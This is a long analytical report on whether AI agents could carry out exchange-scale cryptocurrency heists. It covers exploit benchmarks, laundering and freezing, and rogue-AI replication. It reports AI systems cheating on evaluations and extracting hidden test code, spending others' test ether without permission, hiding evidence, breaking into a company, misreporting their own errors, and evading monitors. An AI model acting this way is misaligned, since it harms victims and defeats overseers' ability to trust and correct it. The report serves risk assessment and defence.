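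GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 in a search that cost $3,476. The profit was $218, not counting the cost of building the agent. The search cost averaged $1.22 per contract, and the value of the flaws averaged about $1.30 per contract.

At that rate, matching the $6.34 billion taken from Binance would mean searching about 4.9 billion contracts, at a cost of about $6 billion. There are nowhere near that many suitable contracts. Cheaper AI that cut the search cost by 90% would have raised the profit to about $3,350, but the flaws would still have been worth only $3,694. To match the Binance theft, an attacker would need to find flaws in contracts that hold far more money.

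Profit also depends on timing and competition. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. An anonymous "whitehat" rescued the money at risk from that flaw. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

These figures come from models released in 2025, and newer ones would probably find more. The search shows that small, automated thefts were already close to breaking even.

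### Why the simulated totals don't predict income

A few contracts account for most of the money in these tests. The theft from the exchange Uranium made up 92% of A1's $9.33 million, and two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million in SCONE-bench's recent cases. The 12 targets in the May 2026 update included Truebit, a computing service that lost about $26 million in the real theft. If Mythos Preview took the same amount, Truebit made up about three-quarters of its $35 million.

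Real thefts are just as uneven in size. The median theft in CyberChainBench's collection was $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million, and one theft of $513 million made up nearly half of the total. How much an agent takes depends heavily on whether it solves one or two particular cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost identical scores (43.3% and 43.7%), but GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million and GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million.

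This makes the growth rates hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount stolen in simulations had recently been doubling every 0.7 months. Another six months at that rate would turn the $35 million into about $13 billion, far more than the 12 contracts ever held, and Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12.

The researchers also chose contracts that they knew had flaws, whereas a real attacker wastes most attempts on contracts without any. But the totals can also be too low. A1 took $8.6 million from its copy of Uranium, while the real thieves took $40.8 million. Agents are also getting better at extracting money from a flaw once they find it. On one SCONE-bench target, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw more thoroughly.

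### Have thieves used AI to find flaws?

AI agents can probably work out how to make a wallet or smart contract release funds, but nobody has confirmed that they did so in the best-known cases. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn, who considers the Truebit theft a likely candidate for AI involvement because the flaw was in old code. Several other researchers also suspected AI. Gizmodo's *AI Is Getting Better at Hacking Crypto's Smart Contracts* reports that after thieves took $120 million from Balancer in November 2025, the former US cyber-security official Chris Krebs thought the sophistication of their code might point to AI.

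Patterns across many thefts are more informative than any single theft. According to an account republished by the cryptocurrency exchange LCX, the security firm CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited contracts at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. One would expect attackers to target old contracts if searching for flaws became much easier, since few people had thought these contracts worth checking again.

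zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites a monthly count of cryptocurrency hacks by PeckShield, another security firm. It rose from 16 in January 2026 to a record 50 in August, when losses came to $136 million, or about $2.7 million per hack. That was about half of July's total. More frequent but smaller thefts would fit the use of AI, though the count also includes hacks that had nothing to do with code flaws. Cryptocurrency may be an early exception to Epoch AI's observation that attacks had not risen along with the number of flaws that software companies were fixing.

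Public evidence of AI involvement is stronger on the victim's side than on the attacker's. In August 2026, thieves took over $100 million in bitcoin through a flaw in Coldcard, a device for storing private keys. Its maker, Coinkite, had used AI to review the software, but the AI missed the flaw, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). A lending service also lost $1.78 million because of a wrong price in code that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Claude-Generated Code Linked to $1.78M DeFi Hack*.

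### Would the skill carry over to a private signing system?

Some of the skill agents show with smart contracts should carry over to exchanges. An agent inside an exchange would have to read unfamiliar code, work out which requests the signing service accepts, and construct one that passes. Agents already do similar things with smart contracts. About 21% of the thefts in CyberChainBench involved contracts whose source code was not public, so agents had to work from the compiled code. Xiao and colleagues expect that as agents get better at this, proprietary software will come under the same scrutiny.

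*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers usually write one attack that works on many victims because studying each victim separately takes too long. Language models could do that study with little human work. This matters more for mid-sized companies with unusual systems that attackers haven't bothered to learn than for the largest exchanges, which already justify months of human work.

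However, an agent can rehearse an attack on a smart contract any number of times. In the A1 experiments, the model o3-pro succeeded in 13.9% of runs with one turn and 54.2% with five. An intruder can't safely rehearse on a live signing service. They could copy the service's code and practise on the copy, but would also have to reproduce any limits and alarms that depend on other systems.

Agents also need information that outsiders don't have. A developer at TrueNorth told Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, that twelve days before the KelpDAO theft, an AI-assisted scan had flagged the bridge's verifier set-up as an unresolved risk. The scan noted an "information gap" about the configuration. The scan had roughly located the weakness, but the thieves still spent weeks inside LayerZero's systems before they could use it.

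A small incident at OpenAI is closer to misusing an approval. One of the company's research models put a smart contract on a blockchain by spending someone else's test ether without permission, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). Test ether has no real value, but spending it requires a valid signature, so the model presumably used access it already had instead of breaking any code.

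### Could code flaws lead to very large thefts without deception?

They already have. The Liquid attackers took $320 million through a bug, and the Coldcard thieves took over $100 million.

The software that protects private keys can have flaws too. THORChain, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, lost $10.8 million in May 2026 through a known flaw in the multiparty computation its vaults used to sign transactions. zkSecurity's own AI tools have found flaws in a library for multiparty computation, although they missed some that the company found later. A flaw in a widely used signing library could expose many companies at once.

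A record theft would also require a flaw in a contract that holds a great deal of money. Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between a contract's complexity and how much thieves took from it. The amount seemed to depend mainly on how much the contract held. Smart contracts hold over $100 billion in total, according to OpenAI, but only a few hold billions each. OpenAI also cautions that heavily used contracts get much more scrutiny than the ones in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit.

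People with limited time have done most of that scrutiny, so AI may find flaws they missed. In early 2026, the security firm Octane used AI to find a serious bug in Nethermind, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network. A theft of several hundred million dollars through code alone therefore looks realistic for a strong AI agent. A theft as large as the Binance one would require a flaw in one of very few places, and nobody knows whether such a flaw exists.

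### Defenders can search first

The owner of a contract can run the same search before putting any money in it, and it costs only $1.22 per contract. In Peng's test, all or nearly all of the agents spotted the flaw in six of the 22 robbed contracts, so scanning them beforehand might have prevented those six thefts.

Gervais and Zhou estimate that searching with A1 becomes profitable for attackers once a flaw is worth about $6,000, but for defenders only at $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if the defender is an outside researcher whose reward is 10% of the money at risk. The contract's owner is in a better position, because they could lose all of that money and have only one contract to search, while an attacker may have to search a thousand to find a flaw.

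Owners still have the harder job in some ways, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the owner has to find them all. The best agents found only 45.6% of the flaws in EVMbench at launch and 37.5% in CyberChainBench. Agents are even worse at repairs. The agent that did best on CyberChainBench's exploit task produced a working repair only 23.4% of the time. zkSecurity adds that AI-generated reports, many of them wrong, are flooding the programmes through which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Someone has to check each report before acting on it.

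Searching for flaws before launch is also much better than searching afterwards. About 72% of the robbed contracts in CyberChainBench had no built-in way to change their code, so an owner who found a flaw after launch would have had to move the money out. In half of the thefts whose timing Gervais and Zhou could reconstruct, the flaw had been exploitable for more than 24 days, which would often have been long enough to do that.

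Some contracts have no owner who will act on a reported flaw. When Xiao and colleagues tried to report the two flaws they had found, one developer never replied and they couldn't find a way to contact the other.

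## Who is needed to move the money after the theft?

Software can spread stolen cryptocurrency across thousands of addresses with almost no human help. Converting a large amount of it into ordinary money still takes people, because it requires bank accounts, cash and somebody willing to take the legal risk. No public evidence shows an AI doing this conversion. An AI that needed only computing power might not have to convert the money, since some sellers accept cryptocurrency.

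### Dispersal in the first hours

Elliptic traced more than 40,000 transactions made in the four days after the Binance theft. At a minute each, making them by hand would have kept seven people working around the clock, while a script can make them at almost no cost.

The skilled work comes earlier, when somebody has to write and test the program, set up the addresses, and decide which assets to move first. The order matters because other people can block transfers of only some of the stolen assets. AI agents can already write attacks on smart contracts, which is harder, so they could probably write this kind of program too.

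### Who can freeze what

Stablecoin issuers did nearly all of the freezing after the Binance theft, because bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them. The table lists who acted. Most of the amounts come from *Binance's $6.4 billion hack*, a policy newsletter by crypto research regulation lab (2026).

| Who acted | What they could stop | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | Its stablecoin, USDT | $1.57bn by its own count, $1.77bn by TRM Labs' |
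| Circle | Its stablecoin, USDC | About $825m |
| Ripple | Its stablecoin, RLUSD | $40.5m |
| World Liberty Financial | Its stablecoin, USD1 | $27.8m |
| First Digital | Its stablecoin, FDUSD | Not given |
| Arbitrum Security Council | Ether and ARB tokens on the Arbitrum network | About $30m |

These amounts add up to $2.69 billion with TRM's figure for Tether, which matches TRM Labs' total of nearly $2.7 billion, and to about $2.5 billion with Tether's own figure. Chainalysis put the frozen amount higher, at about $2.8 billion, and Binance first reported roughly $3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Radar Digital reported that Elliptic had counted $2.85 billion, or 44% of the total, as frozen or seized by 2 November. The counts probably differ because of their dates, the prices used, and whether they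 included coins that exchanges had seized.

Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. On 22 November, Radar Digital reported that Binance would not confirm how much it had received back.

### How much speed mattered

Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the largest withdrawal, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to TRM's timings in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). TRM's Ari Redbord said the two companies blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

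Before the freezes, the attackers moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet set up to swap them for ether. They swapped $325 million, then stopped and tried to hide the other $175 million, according to Chainalysis. The freezes caught that remainder. The swaps took about 20 minutes, a rate of roughly $16 million a minute. At that rate, the attackers would have swapped another $160 million for every ten minutes the freezes were delayed, and would have needed about two and a half hours to swap everything that Tether and Circle froze.

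The attackers probably couldn't have kept up that rate. Each swap needs someone with ether to sell, and they were already losing 12%. A more capable program would not have created more sellers, so I doubt an AI agent would have done much better than a script.

Professional trading firms bought the stolen stablecoins within minutes of the theft. These firms mostly trade by software, so the attackers didn't have to persuade anyone. TRM argues that checking addresses in real time could have warned the firms. Because they mostly trade by software, they could add an automatic check without slowing trade much. It is unclear whether they had a legal duty to refuse the coins.

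An even faster freeze would have saved less than one might expect. TRM says the attackers kept $2.4 billion, made up of more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. About 122,300 of that ether, or 12% of the total value, came from the stablecoin swaps. Much of the rest was bitcoin and ether taken directly from Binance, which nobody could have frozen. TRM's figure also seems to exclude the 233 million stolen XRP, which no issuer can freeze either. This omission may partly explain why Elliptic found $3.24 billion still at the attackers' addresses on 2 November.

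Binance therefore decided much of the outcome before the theft, through how much bitcoin and ether it kept in hot wallets.

### After the first day: Bybit and Binance

Freezes were less of a threat to the Bybit thieves because almost everything they stole was ether or tokens backed by it. Five days after the theft, the FBI warned that they had converted some of the money into bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, spread across thousands of addresses. By 4 March 2025, 11 days after the theft, they had turned 83% of the ether into bitcoin, worth about $1 billion, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. Only 3% of the stolen money had been frozen. Investigators had lost track of 20%, and that share rose to about 28% by late April.

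The Binance thieves seem to have slowed down after an initial rush. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that nine days after the theft, the stolen bitcoin and the attackers' main ether holdings had not moved, while Elliptic had traced about $175 million of other stolen assets into bitcoin.

The money may have moved faster after that. Elliptic's figure for money in wallets linked to the attack fell from $3.24 billion on 2 November to $2.35 billion on 22 November. But lower coin prices or a narrower count could explain part of the drop, and Elliptic had traced only $149 million into mixing, which combines many people's coins to hide where they came from.

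The thieves had no urgent reason to keep moving bitcoin and ether, since waiting doesn't make these coins easier to freeze. They may also have been waiting for attention to fade, or for brokers who could handle such a large amount. By TRM's figures, North Korea stole an average of about $600 million a year from 2017 to 2025, so $2.4 billion is about four years' worth of thefts.

Investigators lost track of about $390 million from the Bybit theft in two months, or $46 million a week. At that rate, they would lose track of $2.4 billion in roughly a year. Converting it all to cash could take longer, because money that investigators can't follow hasn't necessarily been cashed out.

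### The people who turn coins into money

North Korea needs foreign currency and imported goods, which UN sanctions make hard to get. Bitcoin meets that need only when somebody accepts it in exchange for dollars, yuan or goods.

US sanctions give some idea of who moves the money. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese nationals for laundering about $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen from exchanges. In 2023 it sanctioned a trader in mainland China, whom it accused of converting stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and a trader in Hong Kong, whom it accused of working with the first to pay companies. It also sanctioned a representative of a North Korean bank, who arranged such deals for North Korea.

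These cases show the kinds of people involved but not how many. They also come from an opponent of North Korea, and sanctions don't have to meet the standard of proof of a criminal trial. Still, they are consistent with the fact that a state cut off from most banks needs someone with access to them.

| Role | What the person provides | Could an AI agent do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Decisions about how much to sell and when, and records of who owes what | Plausible |
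| Account holder | A legal identity that a bank or exchange will accept | No, without using a real or forged identity |
| Broker | Cash or bank balances, and customers who want cryptocurrency | Not shown |
| Buyer of goods | A company that can sign for deliveries | No, without people behind the company |

The last three roles depend less on skill than on legal standing. An AI agent could probably negotiate a price in writing as well as most brokers can, but brokers are really paid for their access to money and their willingness to risk prison.

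An AI could try to hire a broker online, and the broker might never learn who the customer was, but the AI would then not have carried out the heist unaided. The broker could also keep the money. North Korea can send officials to meet a broker, offer years of future business, or threaten one who cheats. An AI acting alone could offer future business, but it would have little to threaten a broker with.

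I found no case in which an AI system has carried out this work. The Binance theft is a poor test because, according to Elliptic, probably only an insignificant part of the money had been converted to cash by 2 November.

### Exchanges as a way out

A thief can also sell stolen coins through an account at an exchange. This once took very little labour. Reuters' *How crypto giant Binance became a hub for hackers* reports that North Korean hackers stole about $5.4 million from a small Slovak exchange in September 2020 and opened at least two dozen anonymous accounts at Binance within hours. A program could have done much of this work.

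Identity checks make stolen coins harder to move if exchanges enforce them. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported that Binance continued to profit from hundreds of millions of dollars in crime-linked transactions after the plea. So a thief needs only one careless exchange with enough customers to buy the coins.

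When exchanges do act, they can freeze traced money long after a theft. The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack* reports that the stolen money had sat untouched for months when Elliptic saw it moving towards exchanges and alerted them. But Binance and Huobi froze only $1.4 million, or 1.4% of what the thieves had taken. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Sabin that more of the Binance money might be recovered in the same way, if it reaches particular exchanges and they freeze it quickly enough.

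### Would an AI need to convert the money at all?

North Korea has to pay for imports, but a rogue AI's main expense would be computing power. Some companies that rent out computers accept cryptocurrency, so the AI could pay them without using brokers or banks.

An AI also wouldn't need anything like $2.4 billion. The median smart contract theft in CyberChainBench's collection was $49,000. AISI estimated that one attempt on a simulated network with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 costs $46, so $49,000 would pay for more than 1,000 attempts. Conversion is a serious obstacle to spending billions, but a much smaller one for an AI spending a few tens of thousands of dollars on servers.

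There is little evidence on whether an AI could do this in practice. The closest case is the OpenAI research model that spent someone else's test ether, but no seller had to accept that payment.

Real sellers can ask for a verified identity, refuse coins linked to a theft, or cancel the service later. The largest cloud companies generally expect customers to pay by card or bank transfer, so an AI might be limited to smaller suppliers with less computing power to rent. This limit matters more for training a new model, which needs thousands of chips working together, than for running copies of an existing one.

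Tracing is a particular danger for an AI. Blockchain analysis can't directly identify who controls an address, but if investigators recognise a seller's address, they can ask the seller what the customer bought. The answer might lead to a delivery address or a false name if the thief is human, but if the thief is an AI renting servers, it could lead to the machines the AI runs on, which the seller can switch off. The AI would also have to keep paying to stay running, and each payment would give investigators another chance to find it.

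This protection is strongest after a record theft, when several analysis firms publish the thieves' addresses within hours. A $49,000 theft may not get that attention, and a seller who checks payments only against known stolen funds would probably accept the coins. An identity check at the point of sale would work even if nobody had noticed the theft, although an AI could try to get past it by buying an identity, as the scam compounds do.

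## Could an AI system carry out a whole heist unaided?

An AI system probably could not carry out a heist like the ones at Binance or Bybit unaided, based on the evidence up to early December 2026. AI agents have broken into companies without anyone directing them, but nobody has shown an agent taking control of an exchange's approvals or turning stolen coins into ordinary money. A small theft through a flaw in a smart contract requires fewer stages, so it is much closer to what agents can do alone.

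| Stage | Verdict | Basis | Remaining human bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choosing a target and winning trust | Shown under direction | A week of written contact, following a plan that researchers wrote | Live video interviews, meetings in person, verified accounts |
| 2. First access | Shown unaided, against some companies | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had chosen as a target | None at a poorly protected company; unknown at an exchange |
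| 3. Movement through the network | Shown unaided, in part | The same models reached part of Hugging Face's live systems | Unknown where a security team is watching |
| 4. Control of approval | Shown under direction for smart contracts; not shown for company approvals | Agents exploited contracts that researchers had selected | Learning a private signing system, or getting signers to approve |
| 5. Dispersal of funds | Not shown | Scripts do this already, with no AI agent shown | Probably none |
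| 6. Conversion into usable money | Not shown | No known case | Brokers and account holders, unless sellers accept the coins directly |

The verdict on first access overstates what agents can do unaided, because OpenAI had given the models a task and the computers they ran on. Agents could probably write the dispersal scripts themselves, so the verdict on that step may understate their ability.

Even good verdicts on all six stages wouldn't show that an AI system could carry out a whole heist unaided, because each test gives the agent a fresh start and a clear goal, then stops. A thief has to spend weeks using the results of each stage in the next, notice when something has gone wrong, avoid getting caught and pay for everything along the way.

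### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate this by timing skilled people on most of the tasks, running the model six times on each task, and fitting a curve of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can keep running. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

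METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A 50% success rate is enough for a thief only when failures do little harm. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, GPT-6 Astra can do one-day tasks 80% of the time. That would be reliable enough for searching thousands of smart contracts, where a failed attempt costs a few dollars, but not for making a single request to a live signing service, where a mistake could end the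 whole campaign.

These measurements also assume that the model follows the rules. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how the researchers count these attempts:

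| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours (plausible range 5 to 40) |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The usual figure counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for most uses because an employer wants the work done honestly. But it probably understates how dangerous Sol would be to a company, because a thief doesn't care whether the agent broke the task's rules, and tricking a system into revealing its hidden contents is close to what an intruder does. The tests can't establish how large the understatement is.

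### Does this carry over to messier work?

METR's older tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cyber-security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A heist includes some similar work, such as reading a signing service's code, but it also requires judgments that no program can score, such as whether an engineer has become suspicious or whether to wait another week.

Agents do worse at tasks that call for judgment, some of which METR included in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But the gap is closing. On designing evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models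 a year earlier were clearly below it.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own employees' work, from data analysis to planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues treat that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from an employee. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions didn't meet the standard either.

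Agents have improved faster at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. An agent that good could plausibly earn money legally, which weakens one reason for a rogue AI to steal.

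A benchmark of whole workdays comes closest to testing whether an agent can keep track of changing duties. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If the days were independent, Fable 5.2 would have about a 16% chance of completing every day of a five-day week, and about a one in two million chance of completing every day of eight such weeks.

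That last number is far too pessimistic as a forecast for a heist, because an operation can survive most days when something goes wrong. The Binance attackers lost their first foothold in June and still succeeded in October. Whether an agent notices a mistake and can recover from it matters much more.

### Recovering from mistakes

One of Epoch's tests shows how an agent can fail at this. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of recognising its own error.

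In a heist, the same habit could lead an agent to misread a failed request as evidence about the company's rules and then base the next month's work on that error. Human teams also misread evidence, but their members can correct each other, and copies of the same model are more likely than people to share a misunderstanding.

Agents recover well from failure when the system returns a clear error. The A1 agent's success rate at exploiting contracts rose steeply when it could revise failed attempts, and on the Zero Energy range the models repaired their own tools. In both settings, failures were apparent promptly. By contrast, a recruiter whose target stops replying may not learn for weeks whether the engineer has lost interest or called the security team.

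No published test seems to combine the conditions of a company heist: a plan that lasts for months, delayed and ambiguous feedback, and people who react. AISI plans to build ranges with live defenders, which would test part of this. Adding simulated employees and running the ranges for several weeks would test more, but each run would cost far more than current ones, and a small sample would leave a lot of uncertainty.

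### Staying hidden

A fast agent has less need to hide, unless it has to leave everything else alone while it waits for a transfer, as the attackers at Safe did.

Current models don't look suited to such restraint. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also led a wider study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that agents could secretly start limited rogue deployments, but that these would not withstand a thorough investigation.

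METR found the overt misbehaviour reassuring, because a developer that catches clumsy deception would probably also catch something worse. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since they might have learned to evade detection. People outside the company would then find it hard to tell whether a model with a clean record had stopped misbehaving or was hiding it.

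The developer can also monitor an agent more closely than a victim can. It can read the model's reasoning and record every action, while an exchange sees only the traffic that reaches its own systems. An agent that OpenAI could catch within days might therefore go undetected for longer inside an exchange, especially over a weekend.

### Paying for computers and accounts

A rogue AI needs computers to run on. If it is a closed model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stored on its developer's servers, so it would have to copy them out or keep using the developer's machines without being noticed. An open-weight model would avoid this problem but would be some months behind the best models.

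AISI built RepliBench in 2025 to measure these abilities. It covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. With ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and get past simple security to copy weights, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

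That December, AISI reported that success rates on its simplified self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%. Both results are now old, and the models that take over Zero Energy should be much better at copying weights and setting up machines. But hacking skill doesn't give an AI a legal identity, so identity checks are the RepliBench obstacle most likely to remain.

An AI system would also need a regular income. GPT-5's search for new contract flaws brought in only about 6% more than it cost. At that rate, an AI that reinvested the proceeds would need 12 rounds to double its money, and the search had already covered every suitable contract in its sample, leaving none for a second round. Better models would find more flaws, but defenders using the same models would fix some of them first.

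### Why multiplying the stages gives a misleading answer

If the six stages of a heist are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances of completing each one. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time at each stage would complete all six 12% of the time, so it could look impressive at each stage and still usually fail at the whole heist. At 90% per stage, it would complete all six 53% of the time.

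The chances of success at each stage of a heist aren't independent, because a badly run company is easier to rob at every stage. Suppose a heist has six stages. Half of all targets are weak, with a 95% chance of success at each stage, and the other half are strong, with a 45% chance. The average chance per stage is 70%, which would give a 12% chance of completing the heist if the stages were independent. At a randomly chosen target, the chance is instead 37%, about three times as high. Nearly all of the successes would come from the weak companies, and an attacker who could recognise those companies in advance would do better still.

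Allowing a second try changes the result just as much. If the agent could try each stage twice, with an independent 70% chance each time, it would succeed 57% of the time. That figure holds only if the first failure goes unnoticed and the second try has a real chance of working. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten independent tries at 50% would almost always include a success, but ten tries by GPT-5 at one of these tasks would include one at most about two-thirds of the time.

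One very weak stage also severely limits the chance of completing the whole heist. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of five stages and a 2% chance at the sixth would complete all six 1.5% of the time. Perfecting the other five stages would only raise this to 2%, whereas improving the weak stage to 10% would multiply it by five. Better hacking therefore adds little to the chance of a complete company heist while the agent still can't find anyone to convert the money.

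Binance's 57 blocked threats and one known success also don't establish that an AI running hundreds of attempts at once would be certain to get through. If each attempt independently had a 1-in-58 chance of success, 40 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and hundreds would make one very likely.

But that rate covers only getting a foothold. If the agent then had to move through the network, gain control of approvals, disperse the funds and convert them, with a 70% chance of success at each step, only about one attempt in 240 would succeed. It would take about 167 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

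Attempts also differ in effort. Suppose 50 of the 58 were crude messages with no chance of working, and the other eight were careful approaches with a one in eight chance each. The average success rate would still be one in 58, but 40 crude messages would achieve nothing, while six careful approaches would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. AI makes the crude attempts easiest to repeat, so the average rate could badly overstate what repeating them achieves.

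Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If each failure made the next attempt 5% less likely to succeed, 40 attempts would give a 26% chance of success instead of 50%, and unlimited attempts would give only about 29%. Real companies don't learn this smoothly, and Binance's experience in June shows that they can fail to learn at all. An attacker can also move on to a company that hasn't heard about the earlier attempts, so the industry has to share information faster than the attacker changes targets.

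### How would a rogue AI compare with a state group?

TraderTraitor operates from a country that won't arrest its members. It can put people on video calls, send officials to meet brokers, and wait for years before selling stolen coins. It can also keep operating after failed thefts, because the state pays its staff whether or not a theft works. A rogue AI would have no territory, and its computers would belong to companies that could switch them off.

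An AI system's main advantage would be its ability to work in parallel. A human team of a dozen can study only a few exchanges closely, while an AI with enough computing power could study hundreds. This helps most with work that divides into separate pieces. METR similarly counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. More copies of an AI could find more weak companies, but they would not necessarily be better at the long chain of dependent steps inside one of them.

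Coordination would probably be easier in some respects for copies of a model than for human thieves. The copies could share everything they learned about a target almost immediately, and none of them would demand a larger share of the money. AISI has already seen agents pick up accounts and messages that earlier agents left online. But investigators who found a shared record could learn about all the copies at once, and a security tool that recognises one copy's behaviour may recognise the others.

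The AI would also need far less money than North Korea does, and might never need a broker. That makes a record heist a strange choice for a rogue AI. It would bring in far more money than the AI could easily spend, and would draw the attention of the FBI, several tracing firms and every large stablecoin issuer.

Members of a state group that uses AI agents can appear on camera and deal with brokers while the agents search for targets and work through networks. For an exchange holding billions of dollars, such a group is a more pressing threat than an AI acting alone, because the agents don't have to take over the steps that still need people.

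### The argument over rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines the wider danger of AI agents that escape human control, earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that such agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking 5% of the proceeds from email fraud in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers.

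*METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of that analysis, adds that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of computers. Even so, METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat than to tests of general autonomy and adaptability. An AI without those abilities is unlikely to survive long on its own, so testing for them should also give some warning of rogue replication.

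The analysis is more convincing about what capable agents could do than about whether agents will become that capable. Even if no single barrier is decisive, an AI might not get past a dozen ordinary ones, such as a cancelled account or a seller who asks for identification. The income estimate also assumes that agents could take a share of a fraud market from experienced criminals, who can use AI themselves and already have people to collect the money.

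Another objection is that a rogue AI would be competing with better-resourced AI systems. Its developer would probably have more computing power and a newer model, and could use both to look for it. This is a good argument against a rogue AI growing very large, but it is weaker against a small one, because people don't search very hard for a few rented computers if the rent is paid.

Evidence since 2024 has strengthened both sides of the dispute. Models have broken out of test environments and into a real company, Hugging Face, which would have sounded speculative when METR wrote its analysis. But that break-in doesn't establish that a model could pay for its own computers or keep operating for months after its developer noticed. The dispute now depends less on hacking ability and more on judgment, persistence and access to services that require a legal identity.

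### What forecasters expect next

Forecasters who follow these measurements have repeatedly underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the January forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is roughly 40 hours, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

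All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast changed after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

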